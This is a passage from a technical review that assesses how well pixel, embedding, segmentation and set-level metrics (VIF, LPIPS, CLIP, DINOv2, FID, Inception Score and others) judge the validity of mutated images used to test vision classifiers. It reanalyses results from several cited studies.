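Here s² is the local variance of the seed's detail, and σₙ² is a constant that represents noise in the viewer's visual system. The score is 1 if all the information survived and 0 if none did. An increase in contrast (g above 1) can push the score above 1.

If s² is 100 times σₙ² everywhere, halving the contrast gives a VIF of log 26 / log 101, or 0.71. Keeping the contrast the same and adding noise with nine times the variance of the viewer's own gives log 11 / log 101, or 0.52. Adding 50 to every pixel changes no detail, so VIF stays at 1, which is the right result for the brightened digit.

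VIF also works poorly for shifts and other mutations that move image content. After a shift, the seed's detail is no longer in the same place, so the best-fitting g is close to zero and the formula treats the moved stroke as noise. VIF suits mutations that weaken the image or add something like random noise to it, such as blur, contrast changes and compression.

### A limit taken from human performance

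The limits in DeepHunter and DeepTest are fixed numbers, with no experiment that ties them to what people can see. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues measured where people begin to fail and derived their limits from that. They rejected MSE because it does not adequately reflect the change people perceive. They also decided against limits on the transformation's parameter, because the same increase in brightness that hides objects in a bright photograph can reveal them in a dark one.

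Their measure, *visual change*, is 1 − VIF, with two exceptions. It is zero if VIF is above 1, because the picture then looks better than before. It is also zero if a separate metric, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, indicates that people can't see the change.

The researchers began with 50 transformations from two software libraries. Using a checklist of computer vision hazards, they identified 45 that could matter for safety, 31 of which could vary continuously in strength. They chose eight of those 31, each matching a different hazard, and applied each to 1,000 ImageNet photographs across the full range of visual change.

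About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupted further processing in the brain, and then chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The ImageNet experiment produced 40,000 answers for mutated images and 40,000 for the originals.

Hu and colleagues sorted the image pairs by visual change, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a one-sided binomial test to find where performance fell significantly below its starting level. They did this for two kinds of performance:

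- For *correctness preservation*, they compared people's accuracy on the mutated images with their accuracy on the originals.
- For *prediction preservation*, they counted how often the answer stayed the same as for the original, whether or not it was right. People are not perfectly consistent, so the starting level was their consistency on the 5% of pairs with the least visual change.

The table shows the largest visual change that people tolerated. The third column gives the lowest acceptable VIF, calculated from the limit for accuracy in the second column.

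| Transformation | ImageNet: accuracy | Lowest VIF | ImageNet: same answer | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB change | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.67 | – | – |
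| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 | – | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's running text has 0.8 and 0.86.)

People could recognise cars after blur had removed nearly all of the information that VIF measures, but colour jitter began to impair recognition when about half of it remained. So although VIF is better suited to human vision than MSE, a limit set for one transformation doesn't carry over to another. If a tester applied the frost limit of 0.84 to every transformation, the check would accept jittered images at strengths where people had begun to fail and reject blurred images that people could recognise.

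The two limits for contrast also differ greatly on ImageNet. People's answers became less consistent at a visual change of 0.28, but their accuracy held until 0.77. This is possible if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy fell first, at 0.63, and consistency only at 0.86. There is no obvious reason for people to behave in opposite ways on the two data sets, so the limits may not be accurate to two decimal places. The method may also set them too high, because a significance test can miss a real drop in an interval, particularly if the interval contains few images.

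The researchers checked whether the limits depend on the photographs used by refitting the performance curves on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. For all eight transformations, the confidence intervals overlapped with those from the full set. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because both subsets were drawn from the full set.

The limits don't carry over to other data sets. For all four transformations tested on both sets, the limit for accuracy is lower on CIFAR-10, and for JPEG compression it drops from 0.94 to 0.60. CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that they look blurry before any transformation, so they have less detail to lose. Hu and colleagues say that the limits hold only for images with the same characteristics, such as road scenes from the same region taken with similar cameras. Ghobari and colleagues, who use a VIF threshold as a baseline for a classifier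 that combines many metrics, give a similar warning about new data sets.

The task also matters, because a glimpse of a car-shaped blur is enough to answer "car" but not to read a number plate or tell a taxi from a police car. A model for a finer task like these needs its own experiment. The researchers argue that this is practical, since the 5,000 answers for one transformation took 1,000 seconds of viewing time, compared with an estimated 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set. The comparison leaves out the time people needed to respond, but the experiment would still take less time if that were included.

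With these limits, Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, noise within the tolerated range lowered the estimated accuracy by only 0.45 percentage points. The model still failed because the requirement allows no loss, and the test could not rule out a loss of up to 1.45 points (calculated from the published mean and standard deviation).

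The limits were also useful for checking ImageNet-C, an existing benchmark of photographs altered at five preset strengths. It goes beyond the tolerated range for brightness, so some of its images may be unfair tests. For noise, blur and frost, it leaves out strong changes that people can handle.

A limit of this kind is sound when the tester applies one known transformation and has measured how well people perform the same task on similar images transformed in the same way. However, the limit describes a group of images, so an individual photograph within it can still be unreadable if, for example, frost covers the only car.

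### Changes of content

A photograph might show a dog in its left half and grass in its right. One mutation replaces the grass with snow, and another replaces the dog with snow. If the pixels change by the same amounts in both cases, MSE, PSNR and every Lₚ distance are the same for both mutated images. Only the first image still shows a dog, but no threshold on these scores can separate the two, because the formulas don't account for which pixels the label depends on.

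A strict MSE threshold can favour bad edits. If the instruction is to replace the grass with snow, an editor that does nothing gets a perfect score, while one that follows the instruction well has to change half of the image. A tester who keeps only images with a low MSE will then collect the edits that align least with the instruction.

An early attempt to score an image's realism after its content was changed used the edges in the image. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) presents MetaOD, which pastes an extra object into a photograph. The detector should still find all the objects it found before, and the oracle ignores the new one. MetaOD generated 292,206 images and reported errors on 38,345 of them, across eight detectors.

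To show that the images still looked natural, Wang and Su computed a *histogram of oriented gradients* for each image and for its seed. A gradient at a pixel gives the direction in which the brightness changes fastest and the strength of that change, so it is large along the edges of objects. The histogram adds up the strengths for each range of directions. The overlap of two histograms, h for the seed and h′ for the mutated image, is the sum of the smaller value in each bin, as a share of the total:

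overlap = Σⱼ min(hⱼ, h′ⱼ) / Σⱼ hⱼ

The average overlap was between 98.0% and 98.9% for every detector, compared with less than 50% for two randomly chosen photographs. Wang and Su took this as evidence that the images were natural.

The figures mainly show that MetaOD leaves most of the photograph unchanged. If the pasted object covers 2% of the image, the edges in the other 98% stay the same, so the overlap will be high whatever the object is. A car on a kitchen table would score about as well as a car on a road. The random pairs show only that different photographs have different edges. Comparing against deliberately absurd insertions would have been more useful.

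The histogram also doesn't measure wrong lighting, missing shadows or wrong perspective. MetaOD gives a pasted car the average size of the other cars in the photograph, which can make it far too large for a spot in the distance. Wang and Su acknowledge that the tool doesn't interpret the pose or meaning of an object. A manual check of about 800 failures covered only the detectors' output, so there are no human ratings of naturalness to compare with the 98%.

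Pixel metrics still have a limited use when a mutation should change only one known region. The tester can compute the MSE over the other pixels, where the seed and the mutated image should match. A high value is direct evidence of poor faithfulness, for instance when an editor was supposed to close a person's eyes but also altered the background. A low value does not show whether the eyes are closed or whether the face still looks like a face.

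## Metrics that compare learned features and segmentation maps

Pixel-level metrics don't distinguish an edit that replaces the dog from one that replaces the grass, but a network that recognises dogs has to compute features that differ between the two. For embedding-level metrics, testers therefore run the seed and the mutated image through a trained network and measure the distance between their embeddings. For driving scenes, testers can make a more specific comparison by using a network to mark the road in both images and a program to compare the marked areas.

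### How a network turns an image into an embedding

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the first layer respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers apply their filters to the earlier maps, so they can respond to larger patterns such as fur or wheels. The grids shrink and the number of filters grows in later layers. ResNet50 turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 maps with 7 by 7 positions each. The network then averages each map over its 49 positions, a step called *pooling*, to produce a list of 2,048 numbers, the image's *embedding*. The classifier's last layer turns these numbers into class scores, but metrics don't use that layer.

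A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from the others. An additional list gathers information from the whole image and usually serves as the embedding.

Most metrics compare two embeddings u and v by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. In an invented example with only two numbers per embedding, the seed's embedding is (3, 4). A mutated image at (6, 8) has a cosine similarity of 1 to the seed because it lies in the same direction, and one at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The *cosine distance* is 1 minus the similarity.

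### LPIPS and its human judgements

*Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity* (LPIPS) compares feature maps from several layers and does not wait for the final embedding. For a seed x and a mutated image y,

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ Σ꜀ wₗ꜀ (fₗₚ꜀(x) − fₗₚ꜀(y))²

Here f is the response of filter c at position p in layer l, scaled so that the vector of responses at each position has length 1. The formula averages over the Nₗ positions in each layer and sums the results across layers. Identical images score 0. The nonnegative weights w come from human judgements and determine how much each filter counts.

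Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected these judgements in a data set called BAPPS. It contains about 484,000 of them, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). In the main task, people saw a small image patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included traditional ones, artefacts of neural networks and the output of real image-processing software. A small network uses the distances from the original to the two versions to predict how many people will choose each, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the choices.

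Zhang and colleagues found that features from deep networks matched people's judgments on this data much better than earlier metrics did, even when the networks were trained without labels. But the participants judged only which patch was closer to the original, not whether a patch looked natural or whether a distorted 5 was still a 5.

### CLIP and DINOv2

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, consists of one network for images and one for texts, which place both in the same space. During training, it receives a batch of images with their captions. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, training raises

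exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ),

the probability of picking the right caption for image i, where τ sets how sharply the model separates the candidates. It does the same for picking the right image for a caption.

Testers can use CLIP to measure how close a mutated image y is to its seed x by computing cos(E(x), E(y)), where E is the image network. They can also measure how well y fits a description by computing cos(E(y), T("a dog in the snow")), where T is the text network. This second score needs no seed and is a candidate for measuring alignment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues compared CLIP scores with human ratings of their edited dog images. Image-text similarities are usually much lower than image-image similarities, so the two scores need different thresholds.

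DINOv2 learns from images alone. A student network receives some crops of a picture, and a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's, receives others. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, so different views of the same picture get similar embeddings. It also learns to fill in hidden patches. The distance between a seed and a mutated image is

d(x, y) = 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(y)),

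where φ is the DINOv2 embedding. Unlike LPIPS, neither CLIP nor DINOv2 learned from people's judgements of similarity.

### What newer metrics add

DreamSim (2023) combines several embedding networks and tunes them on human judgements of generated images that differ in content, such as pose or layout, as well as in distortions. Like LPIPS, it returns a single number, so it can't show whether a mutation changed only the background, as intended, or also the dog.

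Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, address this with a metric called TPIPS, which takes a text prompt naming the aspect to compare, such as colour, pose or background. They generated about 24,000 sets of three images and asked people which image in each set was the odd one out in a given respect. Five people judged every combination of images and aspect, about a million votes in all, and the researchers removed any aspect for which three or more answered "can't tell". They then trained a vision-language model to give each pair of images a similarity s for the named aspect. The predicted probability that image 1 is the odd one out is

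exp(s₂₃/τ) / (exp(s₁₂/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₂₃/τ)),

which is high when images 2 and 3 resemble each other most. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues also collected judgements on the output of 17 image-processing and generation methods that the model had not encountered in training, including image editors. They report that TPIPS agreed with people better than the existing methods they compared it with.

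With the prompt, testers can measure faithfulness separately from the intended change. For example, after replacing grass with snow, they could compare the dog's pose and ignore the background. They would still have to choose the right aspects in advance, and they would miss unplanned changes to any aspect they left out.

A small experiment in *UniSlider* (2026), which presents sliders for controlling the strength of an edit, compares the old and new metrics. The researchers made four versions of each edit, from subtle to very strong, and asked people which of two versions had changed the image more. From 538 answers, they calculated a scale of perceived change for each scene. DreamSim and TPIPS matched the scale best and about equally well, followed by LPIPS and CLIP. The metrics tracked the size of the change about as well as they ordered the edits, which is useful to anyone setting a threshold.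 However, the task was easy because it compared different strengths of one edit to one image. It can't show whether a distance of 0.3 represents the same amount of perceived change for snow as for a new pose. *CLPIPS* (2026), which retrains LPIPS on people's rankings of generated images, notes that similarity metrics still don't fully match people's judgements for a specific task or user.

### Closeness is not naturalness

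All these distances need a seed, but a person can tell whether a photograph looks natural without one. A convincing picture of the dog in deep snow may be far from its seed, and a copy of the seed with a smudge across the dog's face looks wrong even though it is close. An exact copy of an unnatural seed still gets a perfect score.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses LPIPS to measure naturalness. It compares DeepHunter and Sinvad with two other generators: DeepFault, which changes pixels to activate neurons identified as likely causes of errors, and AdvGAN, which trains a network to add misleading patterns. Each generator started from ten groups of 100 correctly classified seeds per data set. The table gives the average LPIPS, computed with features from the AlexNet network, and the share of seeds for which each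 generator caused a misclassification.

| Generator | MNIST: LPIPS | MNIST: seeds misclassified | CIFAR-10: LPIPS | CIFAR-10: seeds misclassified | ImageNet: LPIPS | ImageNet: seeds misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 0.45 | 71% | 0.23 | 72% | 0.22 | 34% |
| DeepFault | 0.17 | 1% | 0.61 | 90% | 0.44 | 43% |
| AdvGAN | 0.12 | 99% | 0.29 | 84% | 0.30 | 32% |
| Sinvad | 0.29 | 89% | 0.56 | 52% | 0.94 | 100% |

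Sinvad's score of 0.94 on ImageNet, the worst score, is justified because it produced invalid images, some of them entirely black, and the classifier failed on all of them. But DeepFault ranked second on MNIST mostly because it changed the images so little. Its average pixel change was 0.13, compared with 2.5 to 9.4 for the other generators, and it made the classifier fail on only 1% of the seeds.

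Mzoughi and colleagues also observe that generators that cause more failures tend to make less natural images. Their MNIST results don't fit this, since AdvGAN has both the most failures and the best LPIPS. Where the pattern holds, it may only mean that larger changes cause more errors, which is little evidence of how the images look. No people rated the images, so the study can't separate these explanations. The researchers call LPIPS a proxy and acknowledge that other measures of naturalness might contradict it.

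Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) are more careful about what their distance means. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, they describe the DINOv2 distance between a generated image and its seed as a "seed-relative proximity measure". Their generator, LATTE, converts the seed into latent form, moves it part of the way towards an "anchor" image of another class, and converts the result back into an image. On MNIST, the average distance was 0.112 for LATTE, 0.135 for Sinvad and 0.159 for Mimicry, and the order was the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

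The distances overlap considerably even though their averages differ. The standard deviations on MNIST are about 0.05. If they describe individual images and the distances are roughly normally distributed, a random LATTE image is closer to its seed than a random Sinvad image is to its own only about 62% of the time.

The distance also can't show where a digit changes its label, which is the main risk when every mutation moves towards another class. Duan, Dwyer and Yang divided each path into ten steps. Beyond the fifth step, the images increasingly resembled the anchor. They made the third step the default because failures levelled off around there while the distance kept growing. For one MNIST classifier, the average distance reached about 0.29 at the fifth step. At that distance, an 8 being changed into a 9 might still be an 8 or might already be neither, and the study has no human labels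 to check this. The researchers therefore treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not a definite error. They are less cautious when they list the distance among their safeguards against invalid mutations, because it could only serve that purpose if it tracked validity.

### How embeddings miss changes

LPIPS averages differences over the positions in each layer, which can hide small edits. Suppose a layer has 13 by 13 positions and a mutation removes a distant pedestrian, changing 4 of the 169 positions by 0.5 each. The layer then contributes 4 × 0.5 / 169, or 0.012, to the score. A faint tint that changes every position by 0.02 contributes more, 0.02. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion is inferred from the formula. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) cites a preliminary assessment in which artefacts on prominent objects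 raised the DreamSim distance more than artefacts confined to the background. That is reasonable for portraits, but in a street scene the pedestrian who matters may be in the background.

Training also teaches a network to discard information its objective doesn't require. A dog classifier should give the same answer wherever the dog is in the image, so its later layers can ignore small shifts. This affects similarity metrics built on such networks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that, for LPIPS-style metrics, agreement with people can fall as the underlying network gets better at classification. In *MS-GS* (2025), a study of 3D scene reconstruction, shifting an image by a few pixels made PSNR and SSIM drop steeply but left DreamSim almost unchanged. DreamSim's score did change when the researchers added blurred blobs of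 increasing size.

A metric that ignores small shifts has an advantage over pixel metrics when a digit moves, but it misses a change that matters when position determines the label, as it does for a model that steers by lane markings. CLIP may also miss changes that matter, such as a hairline crack in an insulator. Captions seldom mention such cracks, so CLIP may not learn to represent them, though this is inferred from its training data rather than measured.

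The embedding network may also miss the same changes as the system under test. Mzoughi and colleagues used AlexNet to assess images meant to test EfficientNetB3, and both networks had been trained on ImageNet. If neither network responds to an edit that closes the gap in a handwritten 3, the system under test repeats its old answer and the metric shows no important change. The tester then mistakes a failure for a correct answer on a valid image. Faint noise that people don't notice can also disturb both networks. The metric then shows a large change, and the tester discards an image that had exposed a real weakness. This reasoning is also untested. Testing it would require human labels for the same mutated images and several embedding networks, some trained on the system's own data and some on unrelated data.

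### Comparing the road before and after a mutation

A mutated image for testing a lane-keeping model must leave the road where it was, but the trees and the sky may change. A *segmentation network* assigns each pixel to a class such as road, vehicle or sky. Running it on the seed and on the mutated image produces two masks of the road, which a program can compare.

One common comparison divides the area that both masks cover by the area that at least one of them covers. If a road is 100 pixels wide throughout and the mutation moves it sideways by 5 pixels, the score is 95/105, or 0.90. The scenery doesn't affect the score, which avoids one kind of pooling, but the score still averages over the road. Suppose the mask has 8,000 pixels, 400 of them at the far end of the road, and the mutation bends that end to the other side. The masks share 7,600 pixels out of 8,400, which again gives 0.90,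 even though the driver should now prepare for a different turn.

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, built an automated validator on this idea and compared it with people. They altered images from a driving simulator in three ways:

- *Instruction-editing* passes a written instruction such as "change season to autumn" to InstructPix2Pix, which may redraw the road as well.
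- *Inpainting* keeps the road's pixels, which the simulator identifies exactly, and repaints everything else.
- *Inpainting with refinement* then reworks the whole picture so that the parts fit together, guided by the edges in the original.

The validator scores the similarity of the two road masks from 0 to 1 and accepts images that score at least 0.9. The researchers chose this threshold using 150 simulator images they had sorted into straight roads, left turns and right turns. They preferred rejecting valid images to accepting invalid ones.

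The human study used 108 pairs of seed and mutated images, half of which the validator had accepted. Participants decided whether both images in a pair showed the same road shape and direction of turn. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the pairs.

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejects | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report 3% false acceptances and 18% false rejections, both as shares of all 87 pairs. Rates calculated from the same table with other denominators are more useful to a tester. Three (6%) of the 51 accepted pairs showed a different road, and the validator rejected 16 (25%) of the 64 pairs that people considered unchanged. Cohen's kappa between the validator and the majority is 0.52. The similarity score itself correlated with people's answers at 0.63.

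Raters reached no clear majority on 3 of the 54 pairs that the validator had accepted, compared with 18 of the 54 it had rejected. They evidently found many of the rejected images hard to judge, so rejecting them may be sensible even where the road had not clearly changed. If all three undecided accepted pairs were invalid, the error rate among accepted images would rise to 11%.

The false rejections lengthened testing. A full test run took 77 minutes with instruction-editing and 53 with inpainting, even though a single edit was faster with instruction-editing (0.9 seconds against 1.2). The run took longer because the validator rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images and the tool had to make new ones. It rejected fewer than 1% of the inpainted images, as expected, since inpainting leaves the road unchanged.

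The validator measures only the road, so the researchers ran a separate survey on realism. Participants found instruction-edited images less realistic than those from the other two methods. Yet instruction-editing caused 411 of the 600 failures across the four lane-keeping models (calculated from the published counts). Baresi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic images may mislead the models, but these images also differed more from the training data, which could also cause failures. The road is usually still readable in instruction-edited images, so most of these failures are probably real mistakes, but it is unclear how many would happen on an actual road.

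An unchanged mask doesn't guarantee an unchanged label either. The researchers left out snow and rain because a slippery road may require different steering even if its shape is the same. In another experiment, on city streets, they applied the 0.9 threshold separately to roads, pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, and found 25 red-light violations that had not occurred in the unaltered simulator. A traffic light keeps its mask when it turns from red to green. Inpainting preserved the lights' pixels, but the faster network that produced the images during the tests redrew the whole image. The human study covered only the shape of the road, so it doesn't rule out that some of the lights had changed colour.

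### Agreement with a driving model instead of people

The mask comparison came from an earlier study that tested it against a driving model's behaviour rather than human judgement. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, used generative networks to make simulator images look like photographs. They had photographs of the same scenes, with 1,064 pairs for detecting vehicles and 197 for keeping a small car in its lane. For each translated image, they recorded how the model's behaviour differed from its behaviour on the matching photograph. They then correlated this difference with 13 existing metrics, ten of which score single images, and with two versions of the mask comparison.

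The table shows the range of each metric's correlation with the model's prediction error over three training stages of each of two translation networks, CycleGAN and pix2pix. The "feature-map difference" works much like LPIPS but without weights from human judgements. If SSIM and cosine similarity are useful, they should correlate negatively with error, since more similar images should cause smaller errors. The other metrics should correlate positively.

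| Metric | Vehicles, CycleGAN | Vehicles, pix2pix | Lane, CycleGAN | Lane, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.28 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Cosine similarity of features | −0.06 to 0.04 | −0.21 to 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.03 | −0.14 to 0.02 |
| Feature-map difference | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Mask difference, all classes | −0.09 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
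| Mask difference, one class | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

For vehicles translated by pix2pix, the detector's error increased with the image's SSIM similarity to the photograph, which is the opposite of the expected relationship. The feature-based metrics show no such clear reversal, but their correlations are weak or inconsistent. Only the mask difference for the relevant class, vehicles or road, has a correlation with the expected sign in every case, and that correlation is at least moderate in most cases.

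The gap between the last two rows fits the argument about pooling. For vehicle detection, the version with all classes mixes errors on cars with errors on sky and surroundings, and most of the correlation disappears. The lane-keeping figures for all classes may be unreliable, because the paper gives the same six values for the model's confidence, which looks like a copying mistake. Even the best metric has limits. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in the error, and one of 0.15 for about 2%. For vehicle detection, its correlation with attention error, which measures whether the model relied on the relevant parts of the image, also had the wrong sign.

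Lambertenghi and Stocco didn't ask people to rate the images, and didn't need to for their purpose. A translated image should make the model behave as it does on the real photograph, so they can attribute a difference in behaviour to the translation. But when a tester adds fog to a seed image, a wrong answer may be a real failure of the model. A metric that perfectly predicted the model's errors would then be a bad filter, because discarding high-scoring images would also discard every real failure.

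## Scores for whole sets of images

Pixel distances, embedding distances and mask comparisons all need an original image. A generator that starts from random noise has none, so researchers score a whole collection of its images instead. The two best-known scores are the *Inception Score* and the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). Both rely on Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Software testers have adopted both scores as a substitute for inspecting mutated images by eye.

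### The Inception Score

For an image x, Inception-v3 outputs a probability p(y|x) for each class y. The average of these probabilities over all N images in the set is p(y), the set's overall mix of classes. The Inception Score is

IS = exp( (1/N) Σₓ Σᵧ p(y|x) · log( p(y|x) / p(y) ) )

The inner sum is large when the prediction for one image differs clearly from the average prediction. A high score therefore requires the classifier to be confident about each image and different images to belong to different classes. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) call these requirements salience and diversity, respectively, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*

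Suppose a classifier has only two classes, dog and cat. A set of 50 clear dog images and 50 clear cat images scores 2, the maximum for two classes. A hundred clear dog images score 1, the minimum, and so do a hundred smears that the classifier rates as equally likely to be either animal. If all the seeds are dogs and a mutation turns half of them into cats, the score rises from 1 to 2 even though half of the images no longer match their labels. The formula also uses no real images, as *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out, so a set can score well without resembling any photograph.

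### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID does include real images. The program runs a reference set of them through Inception-v3 and keeps the 2,048 numbers from the last pooling layer for each image. It then computes the mean μᵣ of these embeddings and their covariance matrix Σᵣ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. It does the same for the images under examination, which gives μₘ and Σₘ. Treating both collections as normal distributions, it computes

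FID = ‖μᵣ − μₘ‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₘ − 2(ΣᵣΣₘ)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows as the average image moves away from the real average, and the second grows as the spread of the images departs from the real spread. Lower is better, and 0 means that both match.

If each image had one number instead of 2,048, the formula would simplify to (μᵣ − μₘ)² + (σᵣ − σₘ)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The table compares three invented sets with them.

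| Set | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little variety | 0 | 1 | 0² + 1² = 1 |
| Displaced | 1 | 2 | 1² + 0² = 1 |
| Too much variety | 0 | 3 | 0² + 1² = 1 |

FID can give the same score to three very different sets of images: one of realistic but very similar photographs, one in which every image is slightly too dark, and one with more extreme images than the reference set, which may be what a tester wants.

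### Consequences for testing

FID cannot be used to judge a single image. A set of one image has a standard deviation of 0, so in this example even a perfectly average image scores 2² = 4, worse than any of the three flawed sets. A set can also score well while containing bad images. If 990 of 1,000 images match the real distribution and the other ten are unreadable, each with a value of 6, the FID is only about 0.01.

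Small sets get worse scores than large sets of the same quality. Even when n images come from the real distribution, their mean differs from the true mean by chance, and the squared error averages 4/n here. That alone adds 0.4 to the expected score of a set of ten such images, but only 0.004 for a thousand. With 2,048 numbers per image, the errors add up. Small sets also give a poor estimate of the covariance matrix, because 100 images can vary in at most 99 directions, so the estimate shows no spread in the other 1,949. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, computed FID from 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, far more than most test runs produce. If a tester compares 80 failures from one tool with 800 from another, the difference in scores will partly reflect the difference in set size.

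The score also depends on the reference images. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (Çağlar and Temizel, 2026) used satellite images of Türkiye as its reference set. Other real images of Türkiye scored about 2, while real images of California and Nevada, which show a different landscape, scored 28.68.

A better generator can even get a worse FID. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, had one diffusion model generate images in 15 to 50 steps. More steps generally gave better images, according to a model that estimates image quality. As the images got better, FID improved against two reference sets of faces but worsened against three broad collections of everyday photographs, including ImageNet. The researchers attribute much of the difference to how tightly a reference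 set clusters in the embedding space. For the broad collections, FID followed the variety of the generated images more closely than their individual quality. No people rated these images, so the finding depends on the accuracy of the quality model.

The most damaging consequence for testers is that these scores penalize unusual but fair images. If the reference set contains only summer streets, an editor that adds convincing blizzards will score worse than one that leaves the images unchanged. In a milder case, Çağlar and Temizel asked 88 participants whether pairs of satellite images showed the same scene. Participants answered correctly for 97% of the unaltered pairs, 94% of the pairs with a rotated image, 92% with a mirrored one and 79% with added noise. Mirroring hardly affected FID, but rotation and noise were among the changes that worsened it most. Rotation improved the Inception Score.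 Part of the effect on FID may come from the empty corners that can appear when a square image is turned by up to 45 degrees, but participants still judged the rotated pairs almost as accurately as unaltered ones.

### Scores in place of inspection

Yuan and colleagues used both scores to argue that images mutated by their tool, DeepWalk, were still recognisable. They considered manual checks difficult because there were so many images and people might disagree, so they measured how close the mutated ImageNet images were to the seeds. DeepWalk's images had an Inception Score of 33.87 and an FID of 54.31. Images from four older tools, including DeepHunter and DeepTest, had Inception Scores between 10.46 and 23.15 and FIDs between 67.06 and 119.89. Yuan and colleagues concluded that DeepWalk's images were more recognisable and "presumably retain the labels".

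The scores can't support the second half of that conclusion, because neither formula uses the seed's label. If a tool turned every dog into a cat and every cat into an equally convincing dog, both scores could stay the same while every label became wrong. DeepWalk also had an advantage on FID, because its generator was trained on the same photo collection that the seeds came from.

The same study has better evidence on whether the mutated images kept their labels. Yuan and colleagues retrained a ResNet50 classifier on images that had caused errors, using the seeds' labels as the correct answers. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.15% to 80.75% with about 7,000 images from DeepWalk and to 78.86% with a similar number from DeepHunter, but fell to 72.16% with the images from DeepTest. Wrong labels usually harm training, so most of DeepWalk's labels were probably right. Asking people to check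 a few hundred of the images would have measured the share of correct labels directly.

Harel-Canada and colleagues used the scores to question a popular testing goal, high *neuron coverage*. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates above a chosen threshold. Several tools try to maximise it, by analogy with the share of program code that ordinary tests execute. The researchers modified two attack algorithms, which alter pixels to cause errors, so that the altered images would also activate more neurons, and produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each.

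For small photographs and driving scenes, Harel-Canada and colleagues then correlated coverage with the Inception Score and FID. They calculated 64 correlations, one for each combination of four networks, two attacks, four thresholds and two scores. Only one was strong and linked higher coverage to more natural images, while 44 linked it to less natural ones. They concluded that maximising coverage is likely to make test images less natural. They also claim that higher coverage invariably raises FID, but 8 of the 32 FID correlations in their table are negative, though none is stronger than −0.31.

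This use of FID is easier to defend than Yuan and colleagues'. All the sets were the same size and contained lightly altered copies of the seed images used as the reference, so sample size and choice of reference should distort the comparison less. FID mainly measured how far the attacks had moved each set from its seeds. Of the two sets the researchers inspected, the one with higher coverage had an FID of 2.96, against 0.10 for the other, and its images were visibly more distorted. The Inception Scores for the driving scenes are harder to interpret, because the score rises with the variety of ImageNet classes in a set, and photographs of roads have little of that variety. Coverage itself is still in dispute. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, critically review one of its newer, layer-wise forms.

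Wang, Yuan and colleagues also reported both scores for the four image editors they compared, but they collected human ratings of the same images as well.

### Three repairs

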